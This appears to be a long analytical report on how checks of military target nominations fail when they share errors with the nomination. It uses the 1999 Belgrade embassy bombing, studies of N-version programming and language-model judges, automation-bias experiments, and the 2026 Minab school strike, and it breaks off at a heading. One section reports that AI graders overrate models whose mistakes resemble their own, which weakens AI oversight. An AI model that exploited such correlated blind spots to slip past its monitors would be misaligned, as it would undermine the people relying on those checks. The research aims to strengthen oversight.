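Cross-referencing can also build a chain of inferences, each dependent on the one before. In November 2023 an Israeli strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three young girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, that other intelligence could have placed a person there, and that a car had then left the residence. The military could have had the wrong house or hit the wrong car. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI in the strike itself but would not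 say whether AI had helped select the target. If three such inferences are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the whole chain is right only 73 percent of the time.

Software could help with some of this by tracing each record to its origin and showing the analyst how many separate origins a file has. Sami's profile would then show one phone instead of five entries, but not who was carrying the phone. Another Israeli soldier told the AP that AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even if the owner lives somewhere else. Somebody has to watch the house to confirm who is inside, which the soldier said people must do before the military attacks it.

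## When the check and the nomination share the same errors

All five entries in Sami's profile depended on who was carrying one phone. A nomination and its check can likewise depend on a single piece of data, such as an MIDB entry that mislabels a school as a barracks. How much this matters depends on how many of a command's errors are in data the check also uses.

### What a shared error costs

Two events are statistically independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other. A check's errors are independent of a nomination's if the check is no more likely to be wrong about a building when the nomination is wrong than when the nomination is right.

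The hypothetical command made 1,000 nominations a day, of which 50 were wrong. Its check missed 10 percent of errors, so it cleared 5 wrong targets a day. This calculation assumed that the check was independent of the nomination process.

Now suppose that 40 percent of the errors, or 20 of the 50, come from data that the check also reads, such as out-of-date entries in MIDB. The check misses all 20. It also misses 10 percent of the other 30, so it clears 23 wrong targets in total:

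50 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 23

The command could buy a second program that is just as good and reads the same data. This program would catch nine-tenths of the 3 errors that slipped past the first one, but none of the 20 shared errors, which leaves about 20. In general, if W is the number of wrong nominations, s the share of errors in data that the checks also read, m the share of the other errors that each check misses, and k the number of checks, then:

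Wrong targets cleared = W × (s + (1 − s) × mᵏ)

As the command adds checks, mᵏ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches W × s. That is the floor, which here is 20.

| Number of checks | Wrong targets cleared, no shared errors | Wrong targets cleared, 40 percent shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20.03 |
| No limit | 0 | 20 |

The formula favors the extra checks by assuming that they miss unshared errors independently of one another. Even so, the first check provides almost all the benefit.

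Even a program that caught every error its data could reveal would still clear 20 wrong targets. If the command instead kept the original program and corrected half of the shared data, the number would fall to 14. A much weaker check could also do better if it had its own source of information. If it caught only half of all errors, including half of the shared ones, using it after the original program would cut the number from 23 to between 11 and 12.

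The overlap also makes a clearance weaker evidence that a nomination is sound. Before any check, a nomination has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the program mistakenly flags 5 percent of sound nominations, clearance by an independent check lowers that chance to about 0.6 percent, but with 40 percent shared errors it falls only to 2.5 percent. The on-screen message would be the same in both cases, so a commander who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of four or five.

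### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The fullest public account is the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), which George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave to a House committee that July.

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. US intelligence officers began considering it in March. They knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates to bomb it. In April an officer consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the headquarters or showed the embassy at the site it had occupied since 1996.

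The officer therefore estimated the location using "intersection" and "resection", land-navigation techniques that the US military teaches for locating distant points. According to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), the officer worked from the known addresses of other buildings in the area. The techniques give only an approximate position, and Tenet said nobody should use them to aim bombs. The building the officer chose, about 300 meters from the real headquarters, was the Chinese embassy.

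The file then went through several reviews, and each one missed the mistake:

- **CIA meetings.** Three meetings reviewed the nomination, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The file carried no warning that the location was uncertain.
- **Coordinates.** Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those that an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had put into a database. Tenet called this a "circular process". A match showed that nobody had mistyped the numbers, but not that the building was the headquarters.
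- **Collateral damage.** Staff searched several databases for sensitive places near the target and found none. All the databases that listed the embassy still had it at its old address, some four miles away.
- **Imagery.** Satellite pictures showed no flags or seals. Officials at the May briefing said that the building's outline matched the map and that it looked like an administrative headquarters, which is what the analysts expected to see.

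"None of those fail-safes worked," one official said at the briefing.

The coordinate check is the clearest example of a shared error, because both sides of the comparison relied on the same mistaken location. The embassy's old address is a slightly different case. No database label led the officer to mistake the building for the supply headquarters, but the same gap in US records allowed both the mistake and the failure to catch it. If the maps and databases had shown the embassy at its new site, the officer would have had reason to reject the building, and the search for sensitive places would have flagged it. Tenet said that correct databases would have exposed the misidentification.

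The number of databases made no difference, since nobody had entered the embassy's move in any of them. US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but the report was about something else and the address never reached the databases. Corroboration didn't help either. Several sources had given the officers the right street address for the headquarters, but the officers relied on one person's estimate of which building was at that address.

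The only person known to have doubted the location before the strike was an intelligence officer whose job had nothing to do with the target. The officer heard of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information a few years earlier that placed the headquarters a block away. On May 4 the officer phoned the task force in Naples about the discrepancy. That evening the officer found supporting information, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. Back at work on May 7, the officer learned that the building was on that night's target list and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. The staff in Naples later said they had understood the officer to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

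This was an independent check, because the officer's memory did not come from the maps or databases behind the nomination. The officer could see that something was wrong without knowing that the building was an embassy. But the process had no step for handling such a doubt, and the check depended on one person happening to hear about the target. CIA and Defense Department staff who knew where the embassy was could also have caught the mistake, but nobody consulted them.

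Software would have run the same coordinate match and database search in seconds, and it would also have approved the embassy as a target. Software that required the file to record how the officer found the location would have helped more. John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that senior officers normally assume a target's location is right when they approve the target. He said they would have questioned this one if the file had named the method. He suggested including the method in future files, with stricter standards for city offices than for oil refineries. A program could easily enforce this by rejecting any urban target whose coordinates came from an approximate method.

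Hamre also said that of the more than 900 targets NATO struck, the embassy was the only one that staff had misidentified while developing the file. That suggests a very low error rate, but it reflects only mistakes that had come to light. Hamre listed 30 cases of unintended damage, and investigators had not yet found the cause of 14 of them. A foreign government will certainly complain if its embassy is bombed, but if the building had been an ordinary Yugoslav office, the United States might not have learned so quickly that it had hit the wrong one.

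The CIA already knew about the weakness. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that two months before the bombing, Tenet had warned in a secret document that the intelligence agencies needed accurate, current databases. Tenet told Congress that agencies often cut database work first when resources were tight, and that they built the databases to catalog targets, not places to avoid.

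This account of the bombing comes from the US government. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented it to China in June 1999, and the State Department later released the text, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reports that the Chinese government called the explanation "unconvincing" and said the United States must have known where the embassy was.

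### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The checks in Belgrade failed together because of missing data. Checks with complete data can also fail together if the people who design them make the same mistakes.

Engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. Knight and Leveson published a large test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

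Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

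The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding rather than to the specification. Programs from different universities also shared failures.

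Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original paper, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the same specification, and 48 programs in three programming languages passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

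Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the method useful. They tried every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and more than two-thirds of the trios never failed.

In the other trios, voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program but left the shared ones almost untouched, and these set a floor on failures. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no trio failed more than 419 times. But the trios that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, so nearly all of them were close to that maximum.

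In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a wider range of problems. They tested code from twelve language models on 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent.

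### Language models that make the same mistakes

A military could also use one language model to propose targets from intelligence reports and another to review the proposals. If the models come from different companies, the review may look independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often models make the same mistakes. They studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the more accurate models also tended to share mistakes when they came from different companies.

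Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others without an answer key. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. A model that reviewed target nominations could approve wrong ones for the same reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. The measure counts two models as similar only if they favor the same wrong answers, and it accounts for each model's confidence. Across nine graders and 39 other models, graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model, from Alibaba, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of those from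 a Meta Llama model. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Newer work puts a number on how many opinions a panel of models is really worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is:

Effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

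A panel is worth its full number of judges when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and only one judge when they always err together (ρ = 1). In between, its worth approaches 1 ÷ ρ as the panel grows, so here too, adding judges has a limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. No number of similar models could have been worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

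More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

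Better models can have more correlated errors and still share fewer of them. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report imply that two of these leading models were both wrong on about 5 percent of the questions, compared with about 16 percent for two of the weaker, open-weight models, whose errors were less correlated. A command should therefore not choose a worse model just because its errors differ more from those of other models. Adding the weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size and slightly raised its accuracy, but the three leading models from different companies were still more accurate on their own.

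A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. On almost every question, at least one of the 15 was right, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

None of these experiments involved real targets, and they have little bearing on a no-strike lookup, which needs no interpretation. They matter for checks where software must read a file and form a judgment. In such checks, a second company's model may repeat the first one's reasoning mistakes even if the file is accurate. If the file is wrong, both models also start from the same false information.

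### Human reviewers and simple slips

Human reviewers aren't perfectly independent either, so it would be unfair to hold an automated check to that standard. The people who checked the Belgrade file used the same databases and trusted the same colleagues. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still made some of the same errors.

People seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions were equivalent to about four to six independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But the estimate treats the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people were giving opinions about sentences, not working for the same headquarters. Analysts with the same training, files and commander could easily be less independent.

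A dependent check is also still good at catching slips. If a planner swaps two digits while copying coordinates, the program can find the mistake by comparing them with the original record. Such slips happen after the data leaves the database, so they do not make the check more likely to fail. In the invented example, the check still reduces the number of wrong targets from 50 to 23 with very little work.

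The collateral damage checks in the Kosovo war also had successes. Officials at the May 1999 briefing said the checks had led them many times to drop targets, choose new aim points or change the method of attack. The databases were wrong about the embassy, but they were good enough to protect many other places.

This is a good reason to add an automated check, but not necessarily to replace a human check with it. Suppose a human reviewer misses 30 percent of ordinary errors and the program misses 10 percent. Suppose also that the reviewer, who knows the city, shares only 10 of the 50 errors with the nomination, while the program shares those 10 and another 10.

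| Arrangement | Shared by both checks (10) | Shared with the program only (10) | Other errors (30) | Wrong targets cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Program only | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Reviewer only | 10 | 3 | 9 | 22 |
| Program and reviewer | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 13.9 |

A command that replaced the reviewer with the program would save a great deal of time and get only slightly worse results, but it would lose most of the benefit of using both. The combination works because the reviewer has information that the program lacks, so a reviewer who only rereads the program's sources would add much less.

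### Testing a check with planted errors

A command can partly measure this problem by planting known errors in a copy of its targeting system that has no connection to live strike orders, and counting how many the check finds.

If testers alter the coordinates in a nomination but leave the database correct, they measure how well the check catches nominations that don't match the database. To test for shared errors, they need to put the same error in the database, for example by recording a school as a barracks and then nominating it. The check will probably miss nearly all of these errors unless it uses another source.

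Suppose the check misses 10 of 100 planted slips and 97 of 100 planted database errors. The two results should not simply be averaged, because the testers chose how many of each to plant. They also need to know how common each kind is in practice, which they could estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of real nominations. If 60 percent of real errors are slips and 40 percent are in the database, the check will miss about 45 percent of them:

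0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.448

The same kind of test can show whether two checks fail independently. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of failures two programs share with the number expected by chance, which is the product of their individual failure counts divided by the number of tests. If one check misses 50 of 500 planted errors and another misses 60, both would miss about 6 of the same errors by chance. If they both miss the same 40, the second check adds little protection. Some of that overlap may occur because certain errors are hard for any check to find, but it is just as dangerous whatever the cause, as Knight and Leveson pointed out about their programs.

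Hossain and colleagues used a related approach with language models as judges. They deliberately introduced shared failures, then used a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose a voting method. They found that an average correlation can be misleading, because when a few judges shared a weakness, it sometimes fell even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. A command should therefore report results separately for each kind of error, such as moved embassies, reused buildings and mistranslated calls.

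Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not establish that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. But a targeting check that misses a tenth or half of errors is much easier to measure, and a few hundred tests would expose a large overlap between its errors and those of the nomination.

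The harder problem is that testers can plant only the errors they think of. One way to find other errors is to leave the database unchanged and submit mock nominations for places the testers already know are protected. They could use a list of schools, clinics and embassies from a source outside the military, confirm the locations, and count how many the check clears. They should include many buildings with a military past, like the school in Minab, because those are more likely to be nominated by mistake. Each protected place the check clears is a real gap in the data that staff can correct immediately. If someone had run this test on Belgrade's embassies in early 1999, the check would have cleared the Chinese embassy.

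## Whether human approvers question a machine's clearance

When a program clears a wrong target because it uses the same faulty record the nomination was based on, the officer who approves the strike can still catch the mistake, but has to look for a problem after the program has reported finding none.

### Following a wrong answer and failing to look

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can cause two kinds of error, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong directions from the machine. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

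An officer makes an error of commission by agreeing with software that labels the warehouse a rocket store, despite photographs of flour sacks. If the software finds no protected site at the warehouse and the officer therefore never asks who works there at night, the error is one of omission.

The main risk with a clearance is an error of omission. An alert gives the officer a specific problem to investigate, such as a clinic 90 meters away, but a clearance does not. Clearances are also usually right. In the invented example with 40 percent shared errors, the program clears about 925 nominations a day, of which 23 are wrong. An officer who reopened 20 cleared files would have a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and could reasonably conclude that rechecking was a waste of time.

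Improving the program would reduce the number of wrong clearances, but officers might be less likely to notice the ones that remained. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### The aircraft identification experiments

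The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task used members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practiced telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and then judged ten more pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered an identification that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

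They switched 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 percent as familiarity grew, and fell to 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error.

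In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They looked for mistakes on the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | West Point cadets | General public |
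|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not take correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Both percentages are shares of all trials, including those where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, their model predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

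The researchers interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The figure in that row is probably too high. They say they analyzed advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but 516 is about the number of times the cadets would have received any AI advice on the easier pictures. Advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts a first answer only half the time. Many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice may already have been right and had no reason to switch.

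The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, and it suggests that military education may help. But the cadets were volunteers at one academy, and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The "tested" adviser was wrong just as often in the experiment, though trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in real life.

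The experiment also did not test omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. The closest thing to a clearance was advice that agreed with a participant's wrong first answer, and the researchers' four outcome categories do not separate those cases.

### Israeli and Australian experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real target approval. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They wanted to know whether people would defer more to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

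*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the more detailed information as three points of source data for each strike.

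Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study compared the AI with human analysts, so the result means that participants did not trust the AI more than they trusted a colleague. They could still have questioned both too little. If source data makes officers readier to approve an AI's recommendation, that helps when the data is right, but three details from an outdated record could make a wrong target more convincing.

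*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. The trainees watched video clips as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached friendly troops carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had AI-style labels on the objects, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but it would probably have detected a strong tendency to obey the labels.

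The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they can see. The officer who approves the strike on the warehouse can't see inside it, and so may have little basis for questioning the program's result.

### When people trust a machine too much or too little

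The experiments suggest that people are wary of AI when they are thinking about a single decision, know the harm could be serious, and can judge the evidence themselves. They are more likely to rely on it too much when they have used a system many times without trouble, have no other information, or need to work quickly.

A person who starts out skeptical of a machine's recommendations can come to accept them routinely. GZERO Media recounts Katrina Manson's description of a US Army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the software at first but came around to it. He later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is only one anecdote, but a short experiment would have recorded his early skepticism and missed his later behavior.

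Survey participants also have no commander demanding more targets. RUSI says the hurried reviews reported in Gaza, such as the 20-second approvals, probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tired analysts. Training people to be skeptical of AI would address only the automation bias.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air defense systems with similar automation. Both can identify aircraft and missiles and, in their most automatic modes, fire unless a person stops them. The Army and Navy taught their crews to use the systems very differently.

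Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and training consisted largely of what a later inquiry called "rote drills". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts these as two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war.

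John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned about relying on this kind of automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. He blames the shootings partly on naive trust in the system and poor crew preparation. According to the CSET report, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the friendly-fire incidents, so a person had to confirm the engagement, and did. Requiring approval didn't help when the crew had learned to trust the identification they were approving.

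The loss of the F-18 also shows how a new safeguard can fail. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired once it was ready. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F-18. The safeguard depended on the officer remembering that the software would fire a ready launcher.

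Afterward, the Army added more oversight of engagements and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that crews still changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force also took over the authority to fire, which added an outside check, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to wait for permission.

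The Navy emphasized human judgment more. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty.

The Navy still made mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels and had been warned of an attack, and under that stress they failed to take in what the system showed. The 1991 manual also told crews that if time was short and they got no correct response from an aircraft, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Doubting the equipment therefore did not necessarily make a crew less likely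 to fire.

Comparing the two services shows that skepticism has to be about the particular claim that could be wrong. For a cleared target, that is usually a claim about what the building is used for, and an officer who distrusts AI in general may not think to question it. Because the services fought in different battles, the comparison can't show how much their doctrine contributed.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, gives little guidance here. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that analyzes intelligence and recommends targets to a commander.

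### Each reviewer relying on the others

Several people usually review a target, but each may assume someone else has verified the facts, as the senior officers did in the Belgrade case.

An automated check gives reviewers one more thing to rely on. An analyst may assume the program has verified what the warehouse contains, when it has only compared coordinates. The lawyer takes the facts from the analyst, so the commander sees a clearance and two approvals even though nobody has checked whether the rocket motors are in the warehouse.

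Suppose a reviewer who checks the original sources finds a particular error half the time. If three reviewers all do this independently, the chance that they all miss it is 12.5 percent. But if each relies on the others and checks the sources for only one file in five, each has a 10 percent chance of finding the error, and the chance that all three miss it is 73 percent. A single reviewer who always checked the sources would miss it 50 percent of the time.

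Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", in which someone who defers to a machine feels less to blame for the outcome because the machine and the commanders who authorized it share responsibility.

A simple countermeasure would be to record who verified each important fact and from what source, much as agencies record their abstentions in vetting. If the record for the warehouse listed an imagery analyst beside "location" and nobody beside "current use", the commander would know that nobody had verified how the warehouse was being used.

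### What the remedies would cost

In the invented example, the automated check saves about 1,850 analyst-hours a day compared with reviewing all 1,000 nominations by hand. The table shows how much of that time four remedies would use if a command applied them to all 925 cleared files. The minutes per file are also invented.

| Remedy | Extra time per file | Extra hours per day | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---|
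| Show the age and source of the data | 30 seconds | 8 | Indirect |
| Require a written reason | 3 minutes | 46 | No known test on target approval |
| Set a minimum review time | 10 minutes | 154 | No known test on target approval |
| Add a reviewer who has not seen the machine's answer | 2 hours | 1,850 | No known test on target approval |

The first remedy is easy to implement and has some support from the Israeli experiments, where more information changed how people judged an AI's recommendation. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would require every recommendation to come with a justification traceable to its data sources. However, nobody seems to have shown that such information helps officers catch a wrong target.

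Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs get people to think critically and verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A green light labeled "high confidence" could have the same effect as telling the cadets that their adviser was extensively tested. It would be more useful to show that the barracks entry was last confirmed in 2014 and that no source outside MIDB supports it, though the database would first have to store that date.

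A written reason helps only if the officer can't copy it from the clearance. Officers can type "valid military target" in a few seconds and would soon do it by rote. It would be better to ask them what evidence shows that the enemy has used the building in the past month, because an officer who can't answer has found a gap in the file.

An officer can wait out a minimum review time without reading anything, and the rule would be impractical for a moving target such as a truck. It limits volume more dependably than it ensures scrutiny. With a ten-minute minimum, 20 officers working twelve-hour shifts could approve at most 1,440 targets a day, however many the software proposed.

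Using a reviewer who has not seen the machine's answer is the most promising remedy for shared assumptions, but it takes the most resources. The reviewer would also need a separate source of information. In the aircraft experiments, participants chose an answer before they saw any advice, and most then kept it. This is consistent with the idea that forming a view first protects people from wrong advice, but the experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

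Reviewing every cleared file this way would use up all the time the program saved, so a command would have to choose which files to review. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) suggests treating human judgment as a finite resource. Suppose that 230 of the 925 cleared files depend on records nobody has confirmed for five years, and that these files contain 15 of the 23 errors. Reviewing only these files would take 460 hours, a quarter of the time saved. The same number of files picked at random would contain about six errors.

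A fairly small experiment could test whether any of this works against errors of omission. Researchers could give each officer a target file with a planted error and no alert. One group would see a green light, another the age and source of the data, and a third no machine result. If one display raised the share of officers who found the error from 20 to 40 percent, about 80 officers in each group (roughly the number of cadets who took part at West Point) would usually be enough to detect the difference.

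## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Showing officers how old their data is would be the easiest of those remedies, and US forces reportedly had a version of it when the war with Iran began. CNN's sources said that the target database carried warnings that some of its intelligence was years out of date, and that commanders approved the targets anyway. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz.

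Satellite images, videos and archived web pages document what happened at the school. Outsiders depend almost entirely on unnamed officials for information about decisions inside the US military, because the Pentagon had apparently not released its investigation by early December.

### The strike and the death toll

School was in session when staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, and they phoned parents to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many pupils were still there when the missiles hit. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), but a father told the paper that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the attack began.

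The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters, with the school at the northern end. Reuters found no other damage within five kilometers between February 28 and March 2. This suggests that US forces hit what they aimed at, and that the mistake was in the choice or description of the target.

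The most careful count of the dead comes from Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm. According to the AP, Airwars has identified 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian figures vary. Reuters reports a total of 175 from the Iranian Red Crescent and a figure of 150 dead students from Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. But *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 as the total for children and adults together. That matches the top of the Airwars range, so the 182 may come from mistaking the total for the number of children.

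### The evidence that the United States did it

An Iranian news agency published a video of a missile hitting the Guard compound. Four of the five munitions experts Reuters consulted thought it was probably a Tomahawk, which the United States has but Israel and Iran do not. A map of US strikes that the Pentagon displayed on March 4 also had a marker at Minab's location.

The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. A US official and another person told the Post much the same, and Michigan Public (2026) carried a similar account from an unnamed official. These reports may share sources, but the physical evidence also points to the United States.

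President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike.

### The military label on the building

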